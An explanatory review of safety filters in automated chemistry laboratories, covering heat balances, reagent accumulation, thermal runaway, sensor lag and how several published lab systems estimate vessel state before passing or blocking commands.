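# Sensors and state estimation in laboratory safety filters

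## What does a laboratory safety filter need to know about a reaction?

In an automated chemistry laboratory, software runs experiments by controlling instruments such as pumps, heaters, stirrers, robot arms and analysers. Sometimes the software follows a fixed recipe. In a self-driving laboratory, an AI system plans the experiment, reads the results and chooses the next step. Either kind of software can issue a command that causes physical harm, for instance by running a pump until a flask holds more reactive material than its cooling can handle. A safety filter is a component that checks each command before it reaches the instruments, then passes, changes or blocks it.

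Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, divide a safety filter into a monitor that checks whether a proposed action keeps the system safe, a fallback policy that always has a safe action available, and an intervention scheme that replaces the unsafe action with the safe one. For a vessel with a dosing pump, the fallback could be as simple as stopping the pump and cooling the vessel. Some intervention schemes switch to the fallback outright. Others choose the permitted command closest to the requested one, so that the pump slows down instead of stopping. Computer scientists who model a system as a sequence of discrete steps call the same device a shield. *Follow the STARs* (2025) describes shields as minimally interfering, meaning that they override a controller only when its actions would otherwise lead to a violation.

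*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), an early paper on the idea, acknowledges that someone has to supply at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. This model is unavoidable if the safe actions depend on the state of the environment, as they do heavily in a chemical reactor. Adding 10 mL of reagent is routine if the previous 10 mL has reacted, but reckless if it has not. Wang and colleagues write the state of the system as a vector x and guarantee that a system that starts in a safe set stays in it. Their guarantee assumes that the monitor has the current x, but in a laboratory the filter has to estimate x from the available instrument readings and log files.

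### State, measurement, record and estimate

The process state is the true physical condition of the reaction, which includes its temperature and pressure, the amount of each substance, how well the contents are mixing and how well the cooling works. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for self-driving laboratories, also includes the positions of equipment, the stock of materials and the progress of the procedure. A measurement is a number that an instrument produces in response to one part of that state, usually at one place. A record is an entry about what a person or program commanded or did, such as an order for the pump to deliver 20 mL or a technician's tick in the box for solvent. A state estimate is the value that the filter calculates for the process state from measurements, records and a model of the reaction. The filter acts on this estimate, which can differ from the true state.

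Records of commands cause trouble because a command and its result usually agree. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve on the reactor's cooling circuit stuck open and let water out for more than two hours. The control room had a signal for the command to close the valve but no indicator of its position. The operators did not replace the lost water, and the upper part of the core overheated. Marsh (2023), in *Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown*, counts the missing position indicator among the root causes and calls the command signal "not an adequate proxy" for the position. In a milder version of the same problem, a robot's gripper can close without holding the mug, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, a survey of robotic systems. Even when nothing breaks, a command takes time to carry out, and *Safe-SDL* warns that the state can move away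 from the expected one during that time.

In 2008, at Corden Pharma in Cork, a reactive chloride went into a vessel without the acetone that should have gone in first. The temperature rose further than expected, the contents decomposed, and one operator died. Gakhar, Rowe and colleagues trace the accident to the missing acetone. The same heat produces a larger temperature rise in less liquid, so a filter that assumed the vessel held the acetone listed in the recipe would have overestimated the heat capacity of the contents and underestimated the rise.

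### Heat, accumulation and runaway

Most industrial reactions are exothermic, meaning they release heat. *Thermal Process Safety* (1993), a handbook from the Swiss chemical industry's expert commission for safety (ESCIS), gives typical values of 55 kJ per mole for neutralising hydrochloric acid and 130 kJ per mole for a nitration. A reaction mixture commonly releases 100 kJ per kilogram, enough to warm it by about 50 K under adiabatic conditions, where no heat escapes.

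Thermal runaway begins when a reaction generates heat faster than the equipment can remove it, according to the European Commission's *MAHBulletin* (2016). A rise of 10 K usually makes a reaction two to three times faster, so heat production grows roughly exponentially with temperature. Heat removal through the vessel wall grows only in proportion to the temperature difference across it. As the contents warm up, the reaction speeds up and the gap between heat production and removal widens. If the temperature climbs far enough, the contents can start to decompose in a second reaction, which is often the greater hazard. Some decompositions release 2,000 kJ per kilogram, and the gas they produce can burst the vessel.

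The potential heat in the vessel depends on how the chemist adds the reactants. In a batch reaction, they all go in at the start, so the vessel contains the full potential heat from the beginning. In a semi-batch reaction, the chemist starts with one reactant and gradually adds the other. If each drop reacts on arrival, the pump controls the heat output, and stopping the pump stops the heat. Few reactions are that fast, so the vessel also contains reagent that has been added but has not yet reacted and can still release its heat. This unreacted reagent is called the accumulation. ESCIS expresses it as a fraction that equals 1 at the start of a batch reaction and stays at 0 in an ideal dosing-controlled one. Stopping the pump prevents further accumulation but does not remove the reagent that has already accumulated.

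### The heat balance and a running example

A heat balance is an account of the heat that enters, leaves and stays in the vessel. In its simplest useful form it reads

C dT/dt = q_rx − UA(T − T_j)

Here C is the heat capacity of the contents, the energy needed to warm them by one kelvin, and T is their temperature. The reaction releases heat at the rate q_rx. The last term is the rate at which heat flows out through the wall into the jacket, a shell of circulating liquid at temperature T_j. U describes how easily heat crosses the wall, and A is the wall's area.

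In this example, a vessel's contents have a heat capacity C = 1.0 kJ/K, about that of half a kilogram of organic liquid. The contents are at 60 °C, the jacket is at 50 °C, and UA is 5 W/K, so the jacket removes 5 × 10 = 50 W. One reactant is already in the vessel, in excess, and a pump feeds in the other (the reagent) at a constant rate over 40 minutes. The full charge of reagent releases 120 kJ, roughly the heat of nitrating 0.9 moles. Spread over 2,400 seconds, that is 50 W. As long as the reagent reacts as fast as it arrives, the jacket removes heat as fast as the reaction releases it, and the temperature stays at 60 °C. The contents must never exceed 100 °C, which could be the solvent's boiling point or the temperature at which a decomposition starts.

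The example assumes a constant volume, no heat loss except through the jacket, no side reaction and even mixing. It also leaves out the stirrer's power, the heat of mixing and the effect of a cold feed. A real heat balance has to account for these. In *The Use of On-line Calorimetry in the Optimisation of Isothermal Semi-Batch Reactors*, Ubrich, Srinivasan and colleagues studied a reaction between propionic anhydride and 2-butanol that releases 62.5 kJ per mole, while mixing the two liquids absorbs 4.2 kJ per mole. Ignoring the heat of mixing would cause an error of about 7% in the heat balance.

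Now suppose that the cooling and the feed both stop at this moment. Nothing removes heat any longer, the accumulated reagent goes on reacting, and the temperature climbs until the reagent runs out. The end point is the cooling-failure temperature:

T_cf = T + Q_acc / C

where Q_acc is the heat that the accumulated reagent can still release. Ubrich and colleagues write the same quantity in terms of moles, and count whichever reactant is scarcer, since the reaction ends when that one is gone. In the running example the other reactant is in excess, so only the reagent counts.

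T_cf stays at or below 100 °C only if Q_acc / C is at most 40 K, which limits Q_acc to 40 kJ. The pump delivers that much, a third of the charge, in 13 minutes and 20 seconds. If the whole 120 kJ went in unreacted, T_cf would be 180 °C. The definition of T_cf also assumes that the feed stops at once. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Glossary* states this condition explicitly for the maximum temperature of the synthesis reaction (MTSR), the highest value T_cf reaches during a run. In the example, each further minute of feed adds 3 kJ, which raises T_cf by 3 K.

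Suppose the controlling software asks for another five minutes of feed. In the worst case, none of it reacts in that time and the accumulation grows by 15 kJ. A filter that cannot interrupt the command can therefore pass it only if the accumulation is no more than 25 kJ beforehand. To check this, the filter needs Q_acc, which the thermometer does not provide.

### A safe reading in a dangerous vessel

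If the reaction in the example never starts, the reagent builds up without producing heat. A temperature controller set to 60 °C warms the jacket from 50 to 60 °C to keep the contents from cooling, so the thermometer in the vessel still reads 60 °C, as it would in a normal run. After 13 minutes and 20 seconds, the unreacted reagent could release 40 kJ, which is the entire margin.

If the reaction then starts, and the reagent lasts five minutes on average before reacting, unreacted reagent that can release 40 kJ of heat initially gives off about 133 W. The jacket, still at 60 °C, removes no heat at first, so the contents warm at 8 K per minute. To hold them at 60 °C, the jacket would have to drop immediately to 33 °C.

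Late starts like this are a familiar hazard in making Grignard reagents, magnesium compounds widely used in synthesis. DeAntonis, SantaMaria and Brenek write in *Preparation of Grignard Reagents* that in production equipment it can be hard to tell whether the reaction has begun, and that the organic halide that feeds it builds up in the meantime.

A temperature below normal can be more dangerous than the normal one, and a filter that only checks for readings above a maximum would miss this. With the same five-minute average at 60 °C, accumulation in a normal run levels off at 50 W × 300 s = 15 kJ, and T_cf is 75 °C. At 40 °C, the reaction is four to nine times slower, by the rule of thumb above. Some 52 to 80 kJ has then accumulated by the end of the feed, which puts T_cf between 92 and 120 °C, closer to the limit and possibly past it. ESCIS describe the same effect in a sulfonation (a reaction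 that attaches a sulfur-containing group) where a dangerous decomposition was also possible. At 90 °C, so much reagent accumulated that a cooling failure would have led straight to the decomposition. At 190 °C, the decomposition was already fast, and 140 °C was the right choice.

A reactor at a British dye factory exploded in 1996 after such a sequence. The process called for a feed of nitrosylsulfuric acid at 30 to 40 °C. Early in the feed the batch overheated to almost 50 °C, and the operators stopped the feed, cooled the batch to 25 °C and resumed. When the feed ended, the available cooling could not hold the temperature, and the explosion threw the top of the vessel about 150 metres. Nobody was hurt. According to CCPS's *Can overcooling a reactor cause a runaway reaction?* (2018), a safety bulletin for plant staff, about 30% of the acid had probably accumulated unreacted while the batch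 was too cold. Laboratory work and simulations suggested that this accumulation might not have caused the explosion on its own, and that a second heat source, such as a steam leak into the jacket, may have contributed. T_cf would not have accounted for such a leak, because it includes only the heat of the accumulated reagent.

Another accident in the ESCIS handbook happened even though the thermometer worked correctly. Someone had accidentally left a stirrer too high in its vessel, so it did not touch the liquid at the start of a sulfonation. The light reactant floated on top of the heavy, cold acid. The sensor in the lower half measured the cold layer, and the control system opened the steam heating fully. As the liquid level rose, the stirrer dipped in and mixed the two layers, and the stored reactants began to react. The runaway ruptured the reactor's cover. The temperature reading did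 not represent the whole vessel because the layers were unmixed, and nobody was measuring mixing, which is part of the process state.

### What the instruments measure

A thermometer measures the temperature at its tip. A pressure gauge responds to vapour and gas, so it is useful when a solvent starts to boil or a decomposition gives off gas, but it may barely respond to dissolved, unreacted reagent.

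Heat-flow instruments measure the reaction more directly. They calculate the heat leaving the vessel, either by multiplying the temperature difference between contents and jacket by UA, or from how much the jacket liquid warms as it flows through. Ubrich and colleagues used the first method in a laboratory calorimeter and recommend the second for production plants, where U can change and is hard to determine during a run. Either method gives the current reaction rate. Adding up that rate over time and subtracting the total from the amount the pump has delivered gives an estimate of the accumulation, and from it an on-line value of T_cf.

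Spectroscopic instruments shine light, often infrared, through or into the mixture and estimate the amounts of particular substances from the light it absorbs. They can detect unreacted reagent directly, which is why DeAntonis and colleagues used infrared for the Grignard problem. Converting the signal to a concentration still requires a calibration, and expressing it as energy in kilojoules also requires the heat of reaction.

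Any of these can leave the filter with wrong information, most simply by being late. Ubrich and colleagues mention an on-line method for polymer reactors that delivers a result about every 10 minutes. In that time, the pump in the running example adds 30 kJ of reagent, three quarters of what the vessel can safely hold.

A reading can also arrive on time but be biased, and the filter cannot detect the bias from that reading alone. If the thermometer in the example reads 5 K low, the calculated T_cf will also be 5 K low, and the filter will allow enough extra reagent to release 5 kJ.

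A reading can also be missing because a cable has broken, a data link has failed or the value is outside the instrument's range. In the dye factory, the batch became hotter than the instrument could record, so the temperature reading was lost just as the reaction was running away.

The remaining possibility is that nobody measured the quantity. In 2012 a tank of acrylic acid exploded at Nippon Shokubai's plant in Himeji, Japan, killing a firefighter and injuring 36 other people. Warm acid had stood still in the upper part of the tank and begun to react with itself. Nobody noticed until white smoke came out of the vents. The European Commission bulletin attributes the late discovery to a lack of thermometers and inadequate temperature monitoring. The running example has the same problem unless the vessel has a spectrometer, because no other sensor on it measures the accumulation, which is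 the quantity the 40 kJ limit applies to.

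## How do existing automated laboratories use their sensor data for safety?

A laboratory robot can collect a lot of sensor data but use very little of it to decide whether a command is safe. The Chemputer, a synthesis robot built at the University of Glasgow, is an early example. It runs recipes written in a chemical programming language called χDL, and its first versions ran them without feedback. In *An integrated self-optimizing programmable chemical synthesis and reaction engine*, Leonov, Hammer and colleagues (2024) equipped it with seven sensors that monitor the reaction continuously. The equipment measures the temperature inside the flask, colour, pH, conductivity, the presence of liquid in the tubing, and the temperature, pressure and humidity of the room. A camera watches for broken syringes, the most common critical failure in the group's experience. Most of these readings go into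 a log, and only a few can change what the robot does next.

### A thermometer that pauses a pump

One of the new recipe steps, AddDynamic, adds a reagent slowly and pauses whenever the flask temperature rises above a threshold. Leonov and colleagues tried it on the oxidation of a thioether (a sulfur compound) with hydrogen peroxide, a strongly exothermic reaction, at ten times the original scale. The published recipe required the mixture to stay below 75 °C during the addition, and the robot added the peroxide to a 25 g batch without exceeding that limit.

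The recipe then called for heating the mixture to 85 °C. The thermometer recorded an exotherm during this step, but the system only logged it, because AddDynamic had ended once all the peroxide was added. Leonov and colleagues do not identify the source of the heat. It could have come from peroxide that accumulated during the addition or from a side reaction that starts only at a higher temperature.

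Limiting the temperature does not limit T_cf. Suppose AddDynamic controlled the feed in the running example and paused it at 75 °C. T_cf would then stay within 100 °C only if the reagent accumulated by then could release no more than 25 kJ. If the reaction never started, the pump would add all the reagent without pausing.

In another experiment, the Chemputer did measure unreacted material. A Raman spectrometer, which identifies substances from the laser light they scatter, tracked the starting material while hydrogen peroxide oxidised it. An optimisation algorithm set the peroxide's addition rate between 0.04 and 10 mL per minute and received one measurement at the end of each run. The continuous readings could be used to study the reaction's kinetics, but they were not used to control the pump. Heat was a minor concern with only 2.5 millimoles of starting material. In a larger batch, the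 same readings could have shown whether the peroxide was reacting as it was added.

In the synthesis of a nitrile from an aldehyde, iodine colours the mixture, and the colour fades as the reaction consumes the iodine. A fixed reading from the colour sensor was an unreliable sign that the reaction had finished, because the light in the room changed. The rate of colour change was more reliable. If a lamp adds a constant amount to every reading, that amount cancels out when the software subtracts one reading from the next. But the rate also falls to zero if the reaction stalls with iodine left over, so it cannot replace a measurement of the remaining iodine.

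All of this took place on real hardware, and changes in the room's lighting were in effect an unplanned test of one sensor. The article does not describe any test in which the temperature probe failed or gave a wrong value, although AddDynamic depends entirely on that probe.

### Contents known only from commands

A probe can measure a flask's temperature, but few laboratories have an instrument that can identify its contents at any moment. Instead, the software usually starts from a known inventory and updates it after every command, assuming the command worked.

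*RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* (Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety filter built for the Hein Lab, an automated chemistry laboratory at the University of British Columbia. RABIT intercepts each command and checks it against a list of rules. For instance, the robot arm may not enter a device whose door is closed, and liquid may go into a container only if it already holds solid. RABIT also keeps a record of each action's expected effect. After a pick-up command, the record states that the arm is holding an object. Once the command has run, RABIT reads the devices' status and raises an alarm if it differs from the record.

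This comparison works only for facts that a device can report. To test RABIT, a collaborator planted 16 errors in experiment scripts that ran on a testbed of inexpensive robot arms, toy devices and cardboard mock-ups. RABIT caught 8 of them at first. After the team modified it and connected a simulator, it caught 13, and it never raised a false alarm. In one missed case, the arm had not picked up a vial and the experiment continued without one. The gripper had no pressure sensor and no camera was watching it, so RABIT had no status reply to check its record against. In another, an arm could not compute a path to an impossible position and silently skipped the move. This can cause a collision if the skipped position was meant to steer the arm around an obstacle.

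RABIT's temperature rule has a similar limitation. It checks the hotplate setting that a program requests against a maximum, which prevents someone from setting 300 °C by mistake. But an exothermic reaction can heat a flask far above the hotplate's setting, and the rule would not detect this. The planted errors were all mistakes in programs, and Wattoo and colleagues did not test what happens when a device reports a false status.

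Staff at the Berlinguette Lab, another automated laboratory at the same university, told Wattoo and colleagues that they had stopped using safety sensors because of the potential for frequent false alarms and malfunctions.

*LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) extends the record to chemical contents. It uses a language model to turn written safety rules into checks that a program can run. For example, a rule that hydrochloric acid must not be mixed with sodium hypochlorite (the active ingredient of bleach) becomes a check on every pour, transfer and mixing command, which blocks any that would combine the two. The check uses a "live laboratory state" that lists the substance, volume, temperature and capacity of each container.

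When a transfer passes the checks, LabGuard updates the contents in these "live" values with the expected change rather than a sensor reading, and later checks rely on the updated record. LabGuard ran only in LabUtopia, a simulated laboratory. Yang and colleagues tested no sensor faults and say that a physical laboratory would need further validation to handle sensing noise and calibration errors.

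In LabGuard's main experiment, unsafe events occurred in 39.5% of simulated runs when a language model without special training produced the checks, and in 23.8% when the complete system produced them. Both sets of runs used a filter, so the improvement comes from translating rules more accurately and doesn't show how much a laboratory would gain by installing a filter. A smaller experiment comes closer to measuring that gain. In a simulated pouring task designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, violations fell from 2.8 per run without LabGuard to 0.6 with it.

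LabGuard also cannot record the progress of a reaction. It can record that a flask contains 200 mL at 60 °C, but not how much of the reagent has yet to react, so it would have no value for Q_acc in the running example. In a separate set of 70 unsafe scenarios, the complete system caught 41. It could not catch another 16 even when people had labelled the rules by hand, because they needed kinds of check that LabGuard does not have, such as tracking an exothermic reaction.

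### How a failed transfer makes the record false

Suppose a pipetting robot is told to move 1 mL of solvent from a bottle to a vial, but its tip draws in air instead. The motors complete every movement, so the robot's log shows a successful transfer. The record now lists 1 mL too little in the bottle and 1 mL too much in the vial. Later transfers do not correct the error, because each update starts from the previous entry. A partial delivery can be worse, because liquid left in a reused tip can end up in another vial. That vial then contains a substance missing from its record, and a check for incompatible chemicals would pass a command it should block.

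The effect of a failed transfer on thermal safety depends on which material is missing. If reagent fails to arrive, the filter overestimates the accumulation and is more cautious than necessary. Missing solvent reduces the safety margin, as it did in the accident at Corden Pharma. If failed transfers left the vessel in the running example with a heat capacity of 0.8 kJ/K instead of the recorded 1.0 kJ/K, the 40 kJ that the filter permits would heat the contents by 50 K instead of 40 K. T_cf would then be 110 °C instead of the 100 °C that the filter calculated.

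Some commercial pipetting robots detect failures such as drawing in air by measuring the pressure in each pipetting channel, but they cost between $100,000 and $300,000. The Opentrons OT-2, a cheaper robot common in academic laboratories, has no such sensor. *AEGIS* (Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) uses a webcam to monitor an OT-2. It takes four images of the pipette tip during each transfer and compares them with a statistical model of normal transfers. If the images look unusual, a vision-language model (an AI model that interprets pictures and text) examines them and decides whether to pause the robot. AEGIS also checks the program for mistakes before the run, but this check cannot predict when the robot will draw in air while running a correct program.

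On recorded transfers, the statistical model caught 23 of 36 planted failures and wrongly flagged 6 of 10 normal transfers. It was better at detecting large errors: it caught all three cases in which three quarters of the liquid stayed in the tip, but only one in three when a quarter stayed. It found one of six air bubbles. Small shortfalls are therefore the most likely to go unnoticed, and they can add up in the record over many transfers.

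Setty and colleagues then tested the complete system on the robot, with five runs for each kind of failure. It detected a missing tip every time and a partial delivery of red or yellow dye in three runs out of five, but it detected no partial deliveries of water. When the vision-language model checked every transfer instead of only the unusual ones, it detected all the partial deliveries of dye but only one of the five with water. Transparent liquid in a transparent tip is hard for a camera to see. Many organic solvents are also colourless, so the water result is probably more relevant to a chemistry laboratory.

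The robot stopped about 13 seconds after a failed transfer. By then the vial contained the wrong amount, and AEGIS does not measure how much arrived. Someone still has to correct the record or discard the vial.

The camera introduces errors of its own. Changes in lighting and camera conditions shifted the statistical model's scores by a factor of about two between sessions. AEGIS compensates by calibrating on the first six transfers of each run, which it assumes are normal. One bad transfer among the six does little harm, but if several go wrong, the calibration can treat a fault as normal. The robot's clock and the monitoring computer's clock also differed by about 25 seconds, which AEGIS has to correct before it can match images to commands. Setty and colleagues dealt with these problems as they arose, but they planted failures only in the pipetting and did not test a blocked, displaced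 or frozen camera.

### Measuring the result of a command

A more direct remedy is to measure the vessel after each transfer. *LabEvolver* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does this with a robot arm that prepares solutions using a balance, a water-quality meter and a depth camera. After the arm pours acid into a beaker, the software updates its state estimate with the new mass from the balance and the new pH from the meter. If the acid never left the test tube, the beaker's mass would not change, which would suggest that the transfer had failed. The arm poured accurately in tests, with 41 of 43 pours of water, sugar solution and olive oil coming within 0.2 g of the target.

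Before each action, LabEvolver checks whether the command is correctly formed, whether it fits the current stage of the procedure, and whether the action and any measurement it involves are physically feasible. The second check, for example, stops the arm from reaching for the pH meter while it is still holding a test tube. If a command fails a check, LabEvolver blocks it and sends the reason to the planning software, which tries again.

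LabEvolver also stores lessons from earlier experiments, which reduced the number of blocked commands. In a task that required a solution of pH 5, the average fell from 6.00 per run to 0.67. These averages cover three AI models, one of which accounted for 15 of the 18 commands blocked in the runs without stored lessons. A blocked command would not necessarily have caused an accident if it had been carried out.

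Mass and pH describe much of what matters when preparing a solution, but they do not indicate how much heat an unreacted reagent could still release. The same gate would therefore need further measurements or a model before it could control the feed in the running example. The gate also depends on accurate instruments, and the article reports no trial with a faulty balance or pH meter. An error in either instrument would enter the state estimate and affect every later decision.

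An instrument outside the vessel can check conditions independently of the vessel's own probe. *Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitoring system designed for an automated laboratory at the University of Liverpool, with infrared cameras aimed at preset places such as hotplates. The cameras measure from 20 to 400 °C, and the team set the alarm at 55 °C for its tests. When a reading exceeds the threshold, the system messages the staff and moves mobile robots away from the possible fire, but it does not switch off heaters or pumps. It also uses other cameras to detect people who have collapsed or are not wearing a lab coat.

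An infrared camera measures the temperature of the surface it faces. In the running example, that would be the outside of the jacket, which is close to 50 °C in a normal run and changes little at first if the contents begin to overheat. But if the reaction fails to start, a camera could detect the jacket warming, which the thermometer in the vessel does not show.

Munguia-Galeano and colleagues tested Chemist Eye in simulation, using data recorded in the laboratory. When a fire was simulated, vision-language models chose new positions for the robots. The models succeeded in 8 to 10 out of 10 cases when the software offered them only safe positions, but in 1 to 6 out of 10 otherwise, and they sometimes sent robots close to the fire. The team did not test camera faults and does not consider Chemist Eye ready for full-scale use as a safety system.

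### The thermal intervention in *Safe-SDL*

*Safe-SDL* combines several of these checks in a design that treats each laboratory operation like a database transaction. The software reserves the equipment, records the current sensor readings and simulates the command in a digital twin, a model of the laboratory updated with sensor data and command logs. The command runs only if the predicted course of events stays within the safety limits, and control barrier functions restrict the command further during execution. In a final confirm phase, the software checks that the measured state matches the intended one.

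The confirm phase could catch a failed transfer if a sensor measures the quantity the transfer was meant to change. The design also calls for comparing the twin's predictions with the measurements over time. If they keep diverging, either the model or a sensor is wrong, and the laboratory may have to restrict its operations until someone finds out which. *Safe-SDL* reports no experiment that tests this procedure with a faulty sensor. The paper describes version 1.0 of the framework and leaves empirical deployment results to later versions.

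It describes one case that looks like evidence of thermal safety, which it calls a documented intervention that prevented a runaway. An AI planner issues a command to inject the catalyst all at once. The digital twin predicts that the temperature would rise sharply to 300 °C, and the safety software rejects the command. The planner then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, and the reaction stays within its limits.

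*Safe-SDL* does not name the reaction, the quantities, the laboratory or the date, and it gives no measured temperatures or separate record of the event. Because the software rejected the first command before execution, the 300 °C figure comes from a simulation that nobody checked against a real mixture. The case illustrates how the design is meant to work but does not demonstrate that it prevented an accident.

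According to the paper, slow addition keeps heat production within the cooling capacity and limits the concentration of reactive species. This makes sense for a reagent that the reaction uses up, but a catalyst speeds up a reaction without being consumed. If the reactants are already in the vessel, all of their potential heat is present from the start, as in any batch reaction. T_cf would therefore begin just as high with slow addition as with a single injection, and stopping the addition would not stop the catalyst already in the vessel.

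## How late are the measurements, and how much safety margin does the delay use up?

A filter can only check a command against readings that describe the vessel at some earlier moment. Before a temperature reading changes, heat has to pass from the liquid through the probe's metal sheath and often through a thermowell (a closed metal tube that protects the probe). An instrument then turns the signal into a number, a network carries it, and the filter picks it up the next time it polls (asks for new data). For a chemical analysis, a sample may first have to travel down a tube to the analyser and wait there for processing.

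Heat moving through metal causes lag, which means the reading starts to change almost at once but takes time to catch up with the true value. Transport and processing cause dead time, a period after a change when the reading does not respond at all.

### How far a thermometer falls behind

The usual model of a lagging thermometer is

τ dT_m/dt = T − T_m

where T is the true temperature, T_m is the reading and τ is the time constant. The larger the gap, the faster the reading moves. After a sudden step in temperature, the reading covers 63% of the step in one time constant and 90% in 2.3 time constants.

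In a runaway, the temperature climbs instead of stepping. Suppose the liquid warms at a steady rate r. After about three time constants the reading climbs at nearly the same rate, so dT_m/dt = r, and the equation becomes

T − T_m = rτ

The reading stays low by the heating rate times the time constant. In effect, the thermometer shows the temperature of τ seconds ago.

Suppose the thermometer in the running example has a time constant of 20 s. If the cooling fails during a normal run, the reaction's 50 W warms the contents at 0.05 K/s and the thermometer reads 1 K low, which hardly matters. But the error grows as the reaction warms and speeds up. If 40 kJ had accumulated at 60 °C when the cooling and the feed stopped, and each 10 K made the reaction two to three times faster, the heating rate would peak at roughly 0.3 to 0.9 K/s. At a steady 0.5 K/s, the thermometer would read 10 K low, showing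 90 °C when the contents were at 100 °C. While the heating is still accelerating, the error is slightly smaller than the current rate times the time constant, so multiplying the highest plausible rate by the time constant gives a safe upper bound on the error.

### Time constants depend on the mounting

Whether 20 s is realistic depends on how the sensor is built and installed. In *Characteristics variation of thermal time constant of thermocouples by the structure changes*, Gam (2009) measured the time constants of 12 thermocouples, which are sensors whose voltage depends on temperature. The time constants ranged from 0.03 to 8.2 s and rose linearly with sheath diameter.

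The surroundings matter as well. Sarnes and Schrüfer (2007), in *Determination of the time behaviour of thermocouples for sensor speedup*, calculated how long sheathed thermocouples take to show 90% of a step. These are their results in seconds for sensors with the junction insulated from the sheath:

| Sheath diameter | Water at 0.4 m/s | Water at 0.2 m/s | Air at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 mm | 0.07 | 0.085 | 4.0 |
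| 1.5 mm | 0.51 | 0.58 | 21 |
| 3 mm | 1.8 | 2.0 | 62 |
| 6 mm | 6.5 | 7.2 | 176 |

Halving the speed of the water slows the 3 mm sensor's response by only 12%, so in a thin, well-stirred liquid a somewhat slower stirrer makes little difference. Moving the same sensor from water to air slows its response 34-fold. A probe whose tip sits above the liquid, perhaps because the vessel is not yet full, therefore responds slowly as well as measuring the wrong temperature. The calculations do not cover still liquids or thick reaction mixtures, which carry heat to the probe less well than flowing water.

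A thermowell can slow the response far more than the sheath does. Power Magazine's *Thermocouple Response Time Study for Steam Temperature Control* describes a coal-fired power plant where engineers expected a response time of 30 s and measured 90 to 100 s. The thermocouples were thin and sat loosely in wide thermowells, but replacing them with ones that fitted hardly changed the response. The main cause of the delay was the thermowell's thick, straight wall. In computer models of other arrangements, a loose fit raised the time constant from 19 to 64 s, and a tip that did not touch the bottom of the well raised it from about 30 to about 300 s. Laboratory tests in molten salt agreed closely with the modelling method.

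In a small glass reactor, a probe in a glass or metal pocket can have the same air gap as one in a steam-pipe thermowell. If the probe's time constant were 300 s and a cooling failure let the contents heat at 0.05 K/s, then after 100 s the contents would be 5 K warmer, but the reading would have risen by less than 1 K.

The sensor's data sheet is therefore a poor guide to its response time in a particular vessel. GlobalSpec's *Maintenance of Process Instrumentation in Nuclear Power Plants*, a handbook summary, concludes that engineers have to measure a sensor's response time in the thermowell where they use it. Faster flow predictably shortens the response time, but a higher temperature can shorten or lengthen it. Sarnes and Schrüfer tested sensors in place by sending a heating current through the thermocouple and recording how its temperature responded.

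### Correcting the lag

Rearranging the thermometer equation gives the true temperature from quantities that the filter has:

T = T_m + τ dT_m/dt

This correction, called lead compensation, adds the missing 10 K when the temperature rises at a steady 0.5 K/s and τ = 20 s. In Sarnes and Schrüfer's example from a helicopter gas turbine, it let a 1.5 mm thermocouple follow rapid changes that a 0.25 mm one recorded directly, though the corrected signal was slightly noisier.

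The noise comes from the slope, which the software calculates from the difference between readings. With one reading per second and τ = 20 s, the corrected temperature is 21 times the latest reading minus 20 times the one before, so a random error of 0.05 K in each reading becomes an error of about 1.5 K in the corrected temperature. Taking the slope over ten seconds cuts this to about 0.2 K, but the slope then describes the heating rate of about five seconds ago, which is too low if the reaction is accelerating. Alarms that respond to the slope itself involve the same trade-off between noise and delay.

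An incorrect time constant causes a larger error. If the software assumes 20 s but a loose fit has raised the true value to 64 s, the reading is 32 K low when the vessel heats at 0.5 K/s. The correction adds back only 10 K, so the filter still underestimates the temperature by 22 K. When the vessel cools, the correction lowers the estimate, and a time constant set too high lowers it too far. A filter that enforces an upper limit can guard against this by using the higher of the raw and corrected readings.

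Sarnes and Schrüfer recommend determining a thermocouple's time constant during operation, because it changes with conditions. They also describe a correction that uses two thermocouples of different diameters. The ratio of the two time constants stays the same as conditions change, so the difference between the readings indicates how far each lags behind the actual temperature.

Lead compensation cannot remove dead time. Until a sample reaches the analyser, there is no signal whose slope could reveal the change.

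### An analysis that arrives five minutes late

A sampling line 2 m long with a 1 mm bore holds about 1.6 mL. At 0.5 mL per minute, a sample takes just over three minutes to reach the analyser. If the analysis takes another two minutes, each result describes the vessel as it was five minutes earlier.

In that time, the pump in the running example delivers reagent that can release 15 kJ, enough to raise T_cf by 15 K. The pump's log records the delivery, but neither the log nor the analysis shows how much of that reagent has reacted. If the reaction stopped just after the sample left the vessel, all 15 kJ would still be unreleased.

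The interval between results adds to the delay. If a five-minute-old result arrives every five minutes, the filter's latest information is almost ten minutes old just before the next result arrives, which almost doubles the unseen feed. Polling adds a smaller delay in the same way. A filter that reads the thermometer every five seconds may act on a value up to five seconds older than necessary.

### A rule for the margin

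Engineers in the process industries limit how long an automatic shutdown may take. A briefing note from InstMC, Britain's Institute of Measurement and Control, calculates this time by adding the response times of the sensor, the logic that makes the decision and the final element, such as a valve. The total must be less than the process safety time (the time from a fault to a hazardous event if nothing intervenes) minus an allowance for a shutdown that triggers late. The note uses the response times expected at the end of the equipment's service life. In its linear model, a sensor that starts with a response time of 20 s and slows by 5% of that each year takes 30 s after ten years.

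*Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from the refining trade magazine PTQ, adds up such delays for a steam system. The thermowell takes 5 to 40 s, the logic 0.5 to 1.5 s, signal transmission 0.5 s, and closing a large valve 9 to 18 s, for a total of about 15 to 60 s. Most of the uncertainty comes from the thermowell. PTQ defines the time available for this response as the time the process takes to go from the trip point to the failure condition.

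For a temperature limit, the budget translates into degrees:

trip reading = T_max − r × (sensor lag + polling + decision + action)

The sensor takes 20 s, polling 5 s, the decision 1 s and the action 4 s, for a total delay of 30 s. At 0.5 K/s the vessel warms by 15 K in that time, so the filter would have to act at a reading of 85 °C to keep the vessel below 100 °C.

That calculation assumes that the action stops the heating, but stopping the pump does not, because the accumulated reagent keeps reacting. Cooling could stop the heating in principle, but contents warming at 0.5 K/s produce 500 W more heat than they lose. With UA at 5 W/K, the jacket would have to be 100 K colder than the contents just to absorb that heat, and jacket liquid takes time to cool. By the time a temperature trip acts, it may be too late to bring the vessel under control.

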